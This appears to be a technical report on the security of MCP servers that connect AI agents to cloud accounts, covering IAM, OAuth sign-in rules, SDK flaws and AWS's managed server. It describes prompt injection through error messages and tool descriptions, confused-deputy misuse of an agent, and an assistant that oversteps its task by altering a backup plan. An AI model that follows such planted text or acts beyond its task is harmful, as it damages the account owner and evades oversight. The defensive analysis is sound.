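# Security of enterprise MCP deployments connecting AI models to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

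## How a language model comes to act in a cloud account

Companies that rent computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud manage it by sending requests to the provider's programming interface, or API, for example to list the virtual machines in an account or to copy or delete a database. Staff send these requests through a web console or command-line tools, and scripts send them on a schedule. Requests now also come from large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants. A model on its own only produces text, so other software has to turn some of that text into requests.

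The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for that software. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Until then, developers wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service, so ten applications and twenty services needed two hundred connectors. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls this the M × N integration problem. With MCP, each application and each service implements the protocol once, which reduces the two hundred connectors to thirty implementations. By July 2026 developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). AWS, Microsoft and Google all offer MCP servers for their own clouds. Security has not kept up with this growth.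 In May 2026 the US National Security Agency examined the protocol in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which describes a flexible, underspecified design that leaves many protections to whoever implements it.

### From a question to an answer

An engineer might ask an AI assistant why last night's backup of the orders database failed. MCP calls the assistant application the host. The host keeps the conversation, sends it to the model and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), enforces consent and security policy. It runs a separate MCP client to exchange messages with each MCP server, a program that offers tools and carries out calls to them. A tool is a single operation, such as listing backup jobs, with a name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines its arguments.

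The client first asks the server for its tools. The server may leave out tools that the caller's credentials don't allow. The host then gives the model the tools' names and descriptions along with the engineer's question. If the list includes a tool for listing backup jobs, the model will probably reply with a structured request to call it, with yesterday's date and the status "failed" as arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them by itself, based on the prompt and the context.

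At this point the host can pause and show the call to the engineer. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it prescribes no form of approval, and the protocol cannot enforce one. Gaire and colleagues regard human approval as the primary defence, and often the only one, against the risks of agents (models that make tool calls in several steps towards a goal). The NSA adds that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or data access without a new request for consent.

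Once the host allows the call, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a short structured message. The server checks the arguments, builds the matching request to the cloud's API and attaches a credential. The cloud verifies the credential, checks whether the identity behind it may list backup jobs and, if so, returns the data. The server puts the data in a tool result, usually as text, and the host adds that text to the model's next input.

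The result might show that the job stopped because the backup service could not use the database's encryption key. The model then calls a second tool to read the key's settings, finds that someone removed the backup service from the key's access list the previous afternoon, and writes the answer. When the cloud refuses a request, the server can also return the refusal as text in the tool result, and the specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry.

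Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. This protects the engineer's privacy, but it also means that the server and the cloud behind it receive a request for failed backup jobs without the reason for it. They therefore have no way to distinguish a call the engineer wanted from one that stray text provoked.

### A local process or a remote server

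MCP has two standard transports, or ways of carrying messages between client and server. The trust boundary, the point where one component must start verifying another's messages, is in a different place in each.

Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the local transport, in which the client launches the server as a child process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places such a server inside the host's trust boundary. The server doesn't require the client to sign in and, without a sandbox, runs with the client's privileges. So it can usually use any cloud credentials that an engineer's command-line tools have stored on the laptop, and the cloud treats its requests as the engineer's own. A malicious server package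 has the same access to those credentials and can also access the engineer's files.

The remote transport uses HTTP, the web's protocol. In Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server is an independent process with a single web address that many clients can connect to. Each message is its own HTTP request. Under the July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced as a move to a "stateless" core, no session connects one request to the next. The trust boundary now runs between client and server. Anyone who can reach the address can try to call a tool, so the server needs the same sign-in and access control as any other web application. The transport rules only recommend authentication, but they require the server to check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request. Without that check, an attacker could re-point a website's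 domain name at a visitor's own machine (DNS rebinding), and the page's scripts could then reach an MCP server running there.

An MCP server that uses HTTP can run on a laptop, where it should accept connections only from that machine, or on a virtual machine in a company's own cloud account. Both are self-run servers, as is any server that uses the local transport. An HTTP server can also be managed, meaning that the cloud provider runs it and the customer connects to it over the internet.

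### How the cloud decides whether to obey

However the call reaches the server, the cloud's identity and access management (IAM) system checks whether the identity making the resulting request may perform that action on that resource. This identity, called the principal, is a user, a role or a service identity that belongs to a program. Permissions are fine-grained. On AWS, for example, listing backup jobs and deleting a stored backup require different permissions.

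The providers use the word "role" differently. On Azure and Google Cloud, a role is a named set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal. On AWS, a role is itself a principal, with its own permissions, which a person or program takes on for a limited time.

All three clouds reject any request that no allow rule covers, and a deny rule that applies to a request overrides any allow rule. An administrator could let the assistant's principal read everything about backups and add a deny rule against deleting them. The deny rule would still block deletion if someone later granted that principal a broader role by mistake.

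A program proves which principal it acts for by presenting a credential. A long-lived key works until someone revokes it, so a leaked key is dangerous for as long as nobody notices. Temporary credentials expire by themselves, typically within hours, but anyone who copies one can generally use it until then. Programs on a cloud machine commonly get temporary credentials from the metadata service, an address that answers only requests from inside the machine. The service supplies credentials for the principal that the customer has assigned to the machine, so the customer doesn't have to store a key there. However, if an outsider can induce a program on the machine to query that address, the program may give the credentials away.

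| Idea | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal for a program | IAM role | Managed identity or service principal | Service account |
| Set of permissions | IAM policy | Role definition | IAM role |
| Allow rule | Allow statement in a policy | Role assignment | Role binding in an allow policy |
| Deny rule | Deny statement in a policy | Deny assignment | Deny policy |
| Temporary credentials | Credentials from the Security Token Service | Microsoft Entra access token | Short-lived access token |
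| Metadata service | Instance Metadata Service | Azure Instance Metadata Service | Metadata server |

### What the client shows the server

A remote MCP server must identify the caller before it sends any request to the cloud. The client usually proves its identity with an access token, a short-lived credential that it presents with each request. A token can carry scopes, which are named limits on its use, such as reading backups but not changing them. It also has an audience, the one service that should accept it. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules require every server to check that it is the named audience of each token it receives.

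Without the check, a carelessly written server could forward a token meant for the cloud's API. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this practice, "token passthrough", for several reasons. It can bypass controls that depend on the token's audience, and the cloud's logs may attribute the request to the wrong source. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

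Scopes and cloud permissions are separate limits, and a well-built server respects both. It should not let someone delete a backup with a read-only token, even if the engineer who signed in has permission to delete it. Nor does a broad scope let a principal do anything that IAM denies. The same guidance lists two common mistakes: relying on a token's scopes without any further check on the server, and requesting every scope at the outset, which gives anyone who steals the token access to tools unrelated to the original task.

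Zhou and colleagues point out that a remote server often accepts tokens from MCP clients and is also a client of another service. The server uses a second credential to call that service. When the service is a cloud API, the operator can have the server use its own permissions for every user, which is called a shared server identity. Alternatively, the server can exchange the user's token for one that carries that user's permissions to the cloud, which is called on-behalf-of access. A shared identity is simpler to set up, but it hides the individual user from the cloud's access checks.

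### A caller that chooses its actions at run time

A backup script makes the calls that its programmer wrote, so a reviewer can read the code, list the calls and grant permissions for exactly those. When a model is the caller, no such list exists beforehand. Gaire and colleagues explain that the model determines the control flow from context, rather than following a path fixed by a developer as a conventional API client does. The same question can therefore lead to different calls, depending on what else the model has read.

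Clouds have for years managed permissions for human administrators, who also choose their actions as they go, and most of the same controls carry over to language models. But an administrator who finds an instruction in an error message will normally recognise it as out of place. A language model receives the engineer's question, the tool descriptions and the text of the error message in one stream, and may follow an instruction from any of them.

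In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text that the model reads and follows as an instruction. In the backup example, the text could sit in a job's error message or a storage volume's label. The attacker needs no access to the backups, only permission to write somewhere the assistant will read. Tool descriptions can also carry such instructions. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected the same client to a WhatsApp MCP server and a second, malicious server. To hide the attack, the malicious server first advertised a harmless tool description, then switched to one that steered the client into exposing the user's messages. MCP's separation between servers did not prevent this, because text from both servers reached the same model.

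The damage then depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In a confused deputy attack, someone with few permissions gets a program with broader ones to act for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an example that needs no hidden text. A company gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. A shared server identity creates the same risk, because the cloud checks only the server's permissions, not those of the person making the request.

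Server-side request forgery (SSRF) tricks a program in a similar way, but the attacker exploits the program's position on the network. An outsider who can choose where a server sends a request can direct it to something that only the server can reach. On a cloud machine, the obvious target is the metadata service, whose reply may contain credentials. MCP clients can be tricked in the same way. During sign-in, a client fetches web addresses that the MCP server supplies, and a malicious server can supply one that leads a client on a cloud machine to that machine's metadata service.

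### Four questions for any deployment

Anyone who connects a model to a cloud account has to establish who is calling and what that caller may do. The caller may be the engineer, the server's own identity or, if the server requires no sign-in, anyone who can reach it. NSA finds that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely. In determining what the caller may do, the cloud's access rules matter more than a tool's description, because the MCP specification tells clients to distrust such descriptions unless the server is trustworthy.

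The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, but finds that many implementations keep no log or only minimal operational data. Even a complete log can be misleading. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker uses a trusted procurement agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit entries look legitimate because they carry the agent's identity.

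The last question is what can go wrong, through mistakes as well as attacks. An assistant with permission to change backup plans could answer the engineer's question correctly but then, trying to help, change the plan in a way that stops the next night's backup too.

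## How MCP clients sign in under the July 2026 specification

MCP clients sign in using OAuth, the standard behind the "Sign in with Google" buttons on many websites. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. The user signs in on the login service's own page, and the application receives an access token.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines how MCP clients sign in to remote servers. The client requests a token from an authorization server, which signs the user in and issues the token. The client must include a token in every call to the MCP server. The authorization server can be a separate login service, such as Microsoft Entra ID, or part of the MCP server itself.

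The specification uses capitalized keywords to show how binding each rule is. Implementers have to follow a MUST, may depart from a SHOULD for good reason, and may ignore a MAY. Authorization is optional, so a remote server that lets anyone in still conforms to MCP. Remote servers that support sign-in SHOULD use this flow, and the MUSTs below apply to developers who have adopted it. Local servers SHOULD NOT use it; they take their credentials from the environment in which the client starts them.

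### Finding the login page

The client's first request carries no token, so the server rejects it with status code 401 (Unauthorized). The response gives the address of a metadata file that lists the server's authorization servers. Servers MUST publish this file, and clients MUST use it. The response SHOULD also list the scopes the request needs, so that a client that only lists failed backups doesn't request permission to delete them. If the response doesn't list any, the client requests the scopes in the metadata file, which should be the minimum for basic use.

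The client chooses an authorization server from the list and downloads a second metadata file describing that server. This file contains the issuer, a web address that uniquely identifies the server. It also contains the addresses for the remaining steps, including the authorization endpoint, where the user logs in, and the token endpoint, where the client later collects the token.

This discovery process lets the engineer add a server by entering a single web address, but it also means the client starts with information from a server that may be hostile. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* notes that the MCP server determines which authorization server the client uses.

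### Registering the client

The client needs a client ID so that the authorization server can identify which application is requesting access. An administrator can register the client in advance, which works well within one company but not for a public assistant that may connect to thousands of unfamiliar servers. With Dynamic Client Registration, the client sends its details to the authorization server and immediately receives a new ID, sometimes with a secret, but anyone can register this way under any name.

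With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's ID is a web address where the application's developer publishes a file. The file lists the application's name and the redirect addresses to which the authorization server may send the browser after login. The authorization server downloads the file and checks the login request against it. An impostor who copies the application's name still cannot publish a file at the developer's address. The redirect check matters because an attacker who gets their own redirect address accepted can receive other people's login codes, as SC Media's *OAuth and OIDC* explains.

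This method has weaknesses too. A desktop application's redirect address is on the user's own machine, where a malicious program could be listening. The authorization server must also download a file from an address that a stranger supplied, so it needs protection against server-side request forgery (SSRF).

### Signing in with PKCE

Before opening the browser, the client creates a random value, the code verifier, and sends only a hash of it with the login request. The engineer signs in and approves access. The authorization server then sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code, a short-lived proof of the login. The client sends the code and the original verifier to the token endpoint, and the authorization server issues a token only if the verifier's hash matches the one sent earlier.

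This technique is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). A malicious application on the engineer's device that intercepted the code would also need the verifier to redeem it before the client does, and the verifier has not yet left the client. PKCE therefore depends on the client sending the verifier to the right token endpoint.

### One token for one server

In both the login request and the token request, the client MUST give the address of the MCP server it wants the token for. The authorization server can then make that MCP server the token's audience. The client MUST include the address even if the authorization server doesn't support this feature, but the token may then not have the right audience.

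From then on, the client sends the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address, which often ends up in logs. On each call, the server MUST check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this server. The server responds with a 401 error if the token has expired or was issued for another service. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without another login, so clients MUST keep it confidential.

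A flaw in FastMCP, a framework for writing MCP servers, shows how audience binding can fail. According to Endor Labs' *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers*, FastMCP's sign-in component ignored the server address in the client's request and issued the token for a general base address. If two servers shared that base address, a token requested for a harmless server could work at a more powerful one.

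Audience binding also explains the ban on token passthrough. Clients MUST NOT send an MCP server any token except one from that server's authorization server, and servers MUST NOT accept or pass on any others. If the backup server forwarded engineers' tokens for the cloud's API, the server or an intruder on it could use them for anything the tokens allow, including operations that none of the server's tools offer.

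Forwarding a token whose audience is the MCP server is no safer. The cloud could accept it only by skipping the audience check, and would then probably accept tokens from other servers too. A server that needs the engineer's permissions in the cloud must get a separate token for the cloud, as in on-behalf-of access.

### Asking for a further scope

The engineer might next ask the assistant to put the backup service back on the encryption key's access list. The current token allows only reading, so the server SHOULD respond with status code 403, "Forbidden", and name the scopes the operation requires. A client that acts for a user SHOULD then start another authorization and request these scopes along with those it already had. If it requested only the new scopes, the new token might allow the change but not reading. An unattended client MAY give up instead. Both kinds of client should limit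 their retries.

This procedure, called step-up authorization, lets the user grant permissions as they are needed, not all at the start. But after one change to the key, the client's token allows further changes until it expires, and nothing in the procedure returns the client to read-only access. The MCP server also decides which scopes to demand, and clients MUST treat its list as authoritative for the operation. If a question about failed backups leads the server to demand deletion rights, the engineer may be able to notice this only on the authorization server's consent page.

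### What changed on 28 July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the differences from the previous revision, of November 2025. These matter most for sign-in:

| Subject | New rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | No session IDs and no opening handshake; each request carries its own protocol version and client capabilities | Removed from the protocol |
| Issuer in the login response | The authorization server includes its issuer | SHOULD |
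| Issuer in the login response | The client compares any issuer it receives with the one it recorded, before it redeems the code | MUST |
| Stored client credentials | The client files them by issuer, never uses them at another authorization server, and registers again if the authorization server changes | MUST |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Deprecated in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents; clients and authorization servers can keep it for compatibility | MAY |

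The issuer comparison defends against mix-up attacks. Duende Software (2026), a maker of login software, explains that these can occur when a client works with several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The client starts a login with the attacker's server, which directs the browser to an honest one. The user signs in there, and the honest server returns a code. The client, which still associates this login with the attacker, sends the code to the attacker's token endpoint. If the response includes the honest server's issuer, the client can detect that it differs from the recorded one and stop before sending the code.

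According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this kind of attack is more common in MCP because a single client typically connects to many servers. The client's comparison of issuers is exact, so even an extra slash at the end of the address counts as a mismatch. If a response has no issuer, the client MUST reject it if the authorization server has advertised in its metadata that it sends one. Otherwise, the client proceeds without the check. Authorization servers SHOULD include the issuer, and the maintainers expect to make this a MUST in a later revision.

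The rule on stored credentials addresses a similar danger. If a client stores its secret under the MCP server's address and that server later lists a different authorization server, the client could send the old secret to the new authorization server.

The move away from dynamic registration had begun by the November 2025 revision, which recommended Client ID Metadata Documents (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the July 2026 revision, clients and authorization servers SHOULD support these documents, and dynamic registration is only a deprecated fallback. The protocol's new lifecycle policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so companies will probably have to support both methods for some time.

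### The Python SDK flaw of September 2026

Many developers use an official software development kit (SDK) instead of writing their own sign-in code. In September 2026, the maintainers of the Python SDK published an advisory about a serious flaw in its sign-in code. Cycode, the security firm that had reported the flaw, published its own account. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) draws on both.

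The flaw was in the discovery step, where an affected client did not always check the login details it obtained through the MCP server. A hostile server could name an authorization server that the attacker ran. It could also supply metadata that named the company's real login service but gave the attacker's address as the token endpoint. In the second case, the browser opened the real login page, so the engineer had no reason to be suspicious. After the login, the client sent the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and its client secret to the attacker.

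The attacker could use these to request a token from the real login service. PKCE didn't prevent this, because the client had sent the verifier along with the code. Cycode completed the exchange in a test and reported that the token had all the permissions granted to the application. The attacker could also keep using the client secret until someone changed it.

Billieres, a security researcher, described the same pattern in an MCP SDK and traced it to a missing check. The code never verified that the issuer in the metadata matched the address the client had fetched the metadata from. The OAuth standard for such metadata requires this check.

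The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. An application was at risk if it connected over HTTP to a server outside its operator's full control while holding credentials for a real login service. MCP servers built with the SDK, clients of local servers and clients that attach their own tokens were not affected. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, but what else an operator has to do depends on the component that handles sign-in:

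| Component | How the client signs in | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| `OAuthClientProvider` | A person approves the login in a browser | Upgrade |
| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` | Unattended, with a client ID and secret | Upgrade and set the expected issuer |
| `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` | Unattended, with a signed statement | Upgrade and set the expected issuer |
| `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` (old 1.x component) | With a signed statement | Switch to one of the two unattended components above |

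The maintainers rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for the two unattended components and 6.5 for the interactive one, where a person must first start a login. A patched client determines which authorization server it expects before it downloads any metadata, and rejects metadata that names a different one.

An unattended client needs an extra setting because it already holds credentials for one particular authorization server and can't rely on the MCP server to identify which one. For these clients, according to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Model Context Protocol's SDK documentation, *client_credentials*, describes this setting as the name of the authorization server to which the credentials belong. The setting is easy to miss because version 1.30.0 announces it with a type of warning that Python hides by default.

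After upgrading, operators should also delete stored client registrations once, because the old ones aren't linked to an issuer. If a client may have connected to a hostile server, they need to replace its secret and revoke its tokens. The fixed versions came out on 7 September, but on 29 September the flaw still had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. Companies that search for vulnerable software by CVE number could easily have missed it.

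The new issuer comparison did not prevent this attack. *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026), part of a compatibility table from the API gateway vendor Zuplo, listed that version at the end of July as the only client in the table that validated issuers, yet it was vulnerable. When the false metadata named the real login service as issuer, the real service's response matched it and the comparison succeeded. According to the specification, the comparison offers no protection if the client took the expected issuer from an unvalidated source.

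The issuer comparison is useful even after a client validates the metadata, because a hostile server can name the attacker's own authorization server, whose metadata sends the browser to the company's real login page. The comparison stops this mix-up attack if the real login service includes its issuer in the response. Companies therefore have good reason to turn this feature on now, although the specification only recommends it (SHOULD).

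The Python SDK has had other flaws that let a server choose where the client sent its secrets. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes one in which the client followed a server's redirect to any other host and sent along custom headers, which could contain an API key.

### The case for and against dropping sessions

Until July 2026, a remote server could assign the client a session ID during an opening handshake, and the client repeated that ID with every request. The maintainers removed sessions mainly because they tied the client to one copy of the server or forced all copies to share a store of session data. Now any copy can handle any request, so operators can add or replace copies freely.

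A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, such as a restore job ID, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers argue that this is often better than a session because the model can see the handle and use it across tools.

The objection is that each developer now has to secure what the protocol used to manage. If a server accepts a restore job's handle from anyone, an engineer who learns a colleague's handle can interfere with that colleague's job. Servers therefore have to check on every call that the handle belongs to the user named in the token. The handle also passes through the model's context, where prompt injection could expose or replace it.

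Confirmation prompts raise a similar problem. A server that needs the user to confirm a deletion can send its unfinished state to the client, which returns it with the user's answer. In the maintainers' example, this state contains the list of files and is encoded but not signed. A server that relied on it without a signature or a similar safeguard might delete files the user had not approved if the list had been altered.

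In *The 2026-07-28 MCP Spec*, a checklist for server developers, Gustavo (2026) warns that several of the changes affect security as well as compatibility. For example, servers must now mark a list of tools as public or private for caching, and wrongly marking it public could let an intermediary show one user's list to another. The maintainers also removed a function for listing a client's long-running tasks because they saw no safe way to limit it to the right client without sessions.

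But sessions had not reliably protected users either. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) records a flaw, rated 7.1, in which the Python SDK's server code matched requests to sessions by ID alone. Anyone who learned or guessed a session's ID could send messages in that session, even if they presented a different user's token. GitLab lists a second flaw, in which sessions never expired and a caller could create them until the server ran out of memory. Neither attack is possible on a server that keeps no sessions. The July revision also allows a server to prompt the user only while it is handling a request from that user's client.

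The change seems sound on balance, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. A single SDK update fixed the session flaw for everyone who installed it, whereas a missing check on handles has to be found and fixed in each server. The risk also depends on whose permissions the server uses to call the cloud. If it uses the engineer's own, IAM can still refuse access to a colleague's restore job. If it uses a shared server identity, the server's own check may be the only thing preventing that access.

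### What the specification leaves to implementers

The specification does not define how an authorization server works internally, so companies have to decide who may sign in, how long tokens last and when to require a second factor. Each MCP server's developer chooses the scopes and which tools they cover. If one scope covers both reading and deleting backups, the server can follow every rule on scopes without limiting the assistant much.

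Developers also have to connect MCP to login services that were not built for it. The MCP server can act as the authorization server for its clients and as an ordinary OAuth client of the company's login service. GitLab describes this arrangement in an advisory about a FastMCP server in front of Entra ID.

The login service then identifies the client as the MCP server, whichever application the engineer is using. If the engineer has approved that client before, the login service may skip its consent page. An attacker could register an application with the MCP server, send the engineer a sign-in link and use the earlier approval to gain access. The protocol's security guidance therefore says such servers should show their own consent screen. It also says the server MUST NOT set the cookie that ties the browser to this login until the user has approved, because an attacker could otherwise bypass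 the screen with a crafted request.

The largest gap in the sign-in rules is that they don't cover how the MCP server gets access to the cloud. The sign-in flow ends at the MCP server, which must not pass the resulting token on. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that authorization in a typical deployment may span several systems and organisations, but the core rules cover only access to the MCP server. The developer can choose to connect the server to the cloud with a shared server identity, on-behalf-of access or a long-lived key in a configuration file. A server that checks every engineer's token correctly and then calls the cloud with an administrator's key still complies with MCP's sign-in rules.

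## AWS MCP Server: the agent acts with the user's own permissions

The AWS MCP Server is a managed server that calls the cloud with the permissions of the user who connected the agent. AWS describes it as a stateless proxy that uses the caller's own IAM credentials. An engineer who can only read backups therefore has an agent that can only read them, while an administrator's agent has administrator permissions.

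AWS (2026) announced the server's general availability on 6 May 2026, after a preview that began in late 2025. The server is free, but AWS charges for the cloud resources an agent uses. The server first ran in two AWS Regions, Northern Virginia and Frankfurt, and AWS added six more on 30 September. An agent can manage resources in every Region from any of these eight.

### A few tools for 15,000 operations

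AWS has more than 15,000 API operations. With a separate tool for each, the descriptions alone would overwhelm a model, so the server offers a small, fixed set. AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* lists nine. Five look up information, such as documentation, the Regions that offer a service, and "skills", which are AWS's written procedures for common tasks. The other four work on the customer's account:

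| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `call_aws` | Makes an API call, for example to list backup jobs |
| `run_script` | Runs a Python program that can make many API calls |
| `get_presigned_url` | Creates a link for uploading or downloading a file in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service |
| `get_tasks` | Checks on long-running work that the agent started earlier |

Such broad tools make approval prompts less useful. Some AI applications let a user approve a tool once and skip later prompts. An engineer who does this for `call_aws` while looking up failed backup jobs has also waived the prompt for deleting backups, because the same tool does both. Rules that refer to tool names can also go out of date. *Multi-profile support*, which AWS updated after the tool list, no longer includes `call_aws` among the tools that need credentials. IAM policies avoid both problems because they refer to the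 API operation, whichever tool the agent uses.

### What the script sandbox can reach

An agent might need hundreds of calls to find every database without a recent backup, and each result would take up space in the model's context. With `run_script`, the agent writes a short Python program that makes the calls, filters the results and returns a list. AWS runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment on its own machines.

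According to AWS, the sandbox has no network access, and a script there cannot reach the engineer's files or shell. The script can still call the AWS API with all the engineer's IAM permissions. The sandbox therefore protects the engineer's laptop but not the cloud account. If a script meant to delete old test databases has a faulty filter, it could delete every database the engineer has permission to delete.

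Data can leave the company even though the script has no network access. The script's output goes back to the model, which may have other tools that can send it elsewhere. If IAM allows it, the script could also use the AWS API to copy files to someone else's storage.

Scripts are also harder to approve than single calls. The approval prompt for a single call shows one operation and its arguments. Before approving a script, the engineer has to read the code and work out which calls it will make, some of which may depend on the results of earlier ones.

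### Four ways to connect

At launch, agents connected with signed requests. AWS's signing method, Signature Version 4 (SigV4), uses a secret key to compute a signature for each request, so the key never leaves the caller's machine. MCP clients don't sign requests this way, so AWS provides an open-source program, the MCP Proxy for AWS, which runs on the engineer's machine and signs the client's requests with the AWS credentials stored there.

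Browser sign-in with OAuth followed in July 2026. The client opens a page of AWS Sign-In, the authorization server, where the engineer logs in and approves the application. AWS supports this for IAM users, for staff who sign in through a company login service, and for the root user, an identity with full access that comes with every AWS account. Connecting an agent as root is unsafe because IAM policies in the account cannot restrict that identity. If the engineer already has an AWS session open in the browser, AWS can reuse it, and the engineer may then see only the consent page.

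An unattended agent can't sign in through a browser. If it already has AWS credentials, for example from the IAM role of the cloud machine it runs on, it can use the client credentials flow. It signs a request to AWS Sign-In and receives an access token.

Later in 2026, AWS added token exchange for applications that have no AWS credentials. The application presents an identity token from another login service, such as the company's own. AWS validates the identity and the permissions of an IAM role, then issues a short-lived access token. A company could use this to connect an agent hosted by another firm without giving that firm a long-lived AWS key.

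| Way in | What the client needs | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests through the proxy | AWS credentials on the same machine | As long as those credentials work |
| Browser sign-in | A person who logs in and approves | One hour per access token, with renewal for up to 12 hours |
| Client credentials | Existing AWS credentials | One hour, or the rest of the AWS session if that is shorter |
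| Token exchange | An identity token from another login service | A short-lived access token |

Only browser sign-in provides refresh tokens. Each refresh token works once and returns a replacement. If anyone presents a used refresh token again, AWS invalidates all tokens for that session, so a thief and the real client cannot both keep renewing from the same token.

An access token contains encrypted IAM credentials that the client cannot read. AWS also binds the token to one client, one MCP server and one user session. Someone who steals the token therefore can't extract the credentials and call the AWS API directly. But binding the token to one server helps less here than it would with a server that offers few operations, because the AWS MCP Server can carry out most of the API's operations.

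### Which clients may sign in

For browser sign-in, AWS uses Dynamic Client Registration, which the July 2026 revision of MCP deprecated but still permits. AWS restricts it to approved agents. Its list of permitted redirect addresses has twenty entries, including ones for Claude, ChatGPT, Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Devin. The list excludes private addresses, even for these products, so a company that has built its own web-based agent has to ask AWS for approval or connect another way.

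The list also includes `localhost`, the user's own machine, which command-line agents need. Any local program can use that address, so AWS's approval probably does little to identify the program requesting access. The engineer has to check that on the consent page.

Administrators can narrow AWS's choice with condition keys, which are facts about a request that an IAM policy can test. AWS's guide to OAuth access describes four:

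| Condition key | What it limits | Values |
|---|---|---|
| `signin:OAuthClientId` | Which application may sign in | The IDs of approved clients |
| `signin:OAuthRedirectUri` | Where AWS may send the result of a login | Addresses, such as those on the user's machine |
| `signin:OAuthGrantType` | Which OAuth flow the client may use | `authorization_code`, `refresh_token`, `client_credentials` |
| `signin:OAuthClientAuthentication` | How the client proves its identity | `none`, `client_secret_basic`, `client_secret_post` |

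AWS also lists a fifth, `signin:OAuthTokenType`, in its permission reference.

One of AWS's example policies allows OAuth access only when the redirect goes to the user's own machine, which would keep out web-based assistants. The policy puts this condition on the permission to approve an application (`signin:AuthorizeOAuth2Access`) but grants the permission to create tokens (`signin:CreateOAuth2Token`) unconditionally. The client credentials flow needs only the second permission, so the policy still allows it. This adds little risk, because an agent that can use that flow already has AWS credentials and could sign its own requests.

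A larger weakness is that the example contains only allow statements, so an administrator whose other policies allow every action could still approve a web-based assistant. To prevent this, a company needs a deny statement for `signin:AuthorizeOAuth2Access` that covers all other redirect addresses.

### Why signing in adds no permissions

Suppose an engineer's agent asks for last night's failed backup jobs. The MCP server first authenticates the engineer from the signature or token. It then adds two condition keys to the request and forwards it to AWS Backup in the engineer's name. AWS Backup checks the engineer's IAM policies, as it would for a request from the web console. OAuth changes only how the server authenticates the engineer, so it cannot add permissions. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) confirmed this in a hands-on test,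 where calls made after a browser login ran with the IAM role's permissions.

IAM policies, not the token's scopes, determine what an agent can do, such as whether it can delete a backup or only read it. The token is scoped to a service, here the AWS MCP Server. When an engineer approves an application on the consent page, the application can use whatever permissions the signed-in identity has. To give an agent fewer permissions, the engineer has to sign in with a more limited role or rely on a policy that treats agents' requests differently.

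During the preview, callers also needed a separate IAM permission, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMCP`, to use the server. AWS announced the end of this requirement in a post summarised by AWS News' *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2 March 2026). The change makes setup easier, but administrators no longer have to decide whether to let someone use the server. Anyone whose AWS credentials work on a laptop can now install the proxy and connect an agent, unless the company has a policy against it. Withholding the two sign-in permissions blocks only the OAuth routes.

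### Two keys that mark an agent's requests

The condition keys that the MCP server adds let an IAM policy recognise requests that came through it. AWS adds them automatically, so an agent cannot leave them out:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request comes through any MCP server that AWS manages.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the particular server, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` for the AWS MCP Server.

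AWS published three example policies that use these keys. The simplest blocks agents across a whole company by denying every action on every resource if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true. The company applies it as a service control policy (SCP), which sets an upper limit on permissions in the accounts of an AWS organisation. People can keep working in the console and on the command line because their requests don't meet the condition.

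An SCP applies even to the root users of the organisation's member accounts, but it has no effect in the management account, from which the company runs the organisation, so that account needs separate protection. Any agent can still search AWS's documentation, because doing so requires no credentials.

The AWS reference for condition keys is inconsistent about `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` when a person calls AWS directly. It gives the value as false but also describes the key as present only on requests from an MCP server. A policy that denies requests when the key is "true" works in either case. A policy that allows deletion only when the key is "false" might not, because if direct calls lack the key, they fail the test too, and the policy allows nobody to delete anything.

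### Reading allowed, deletion denied

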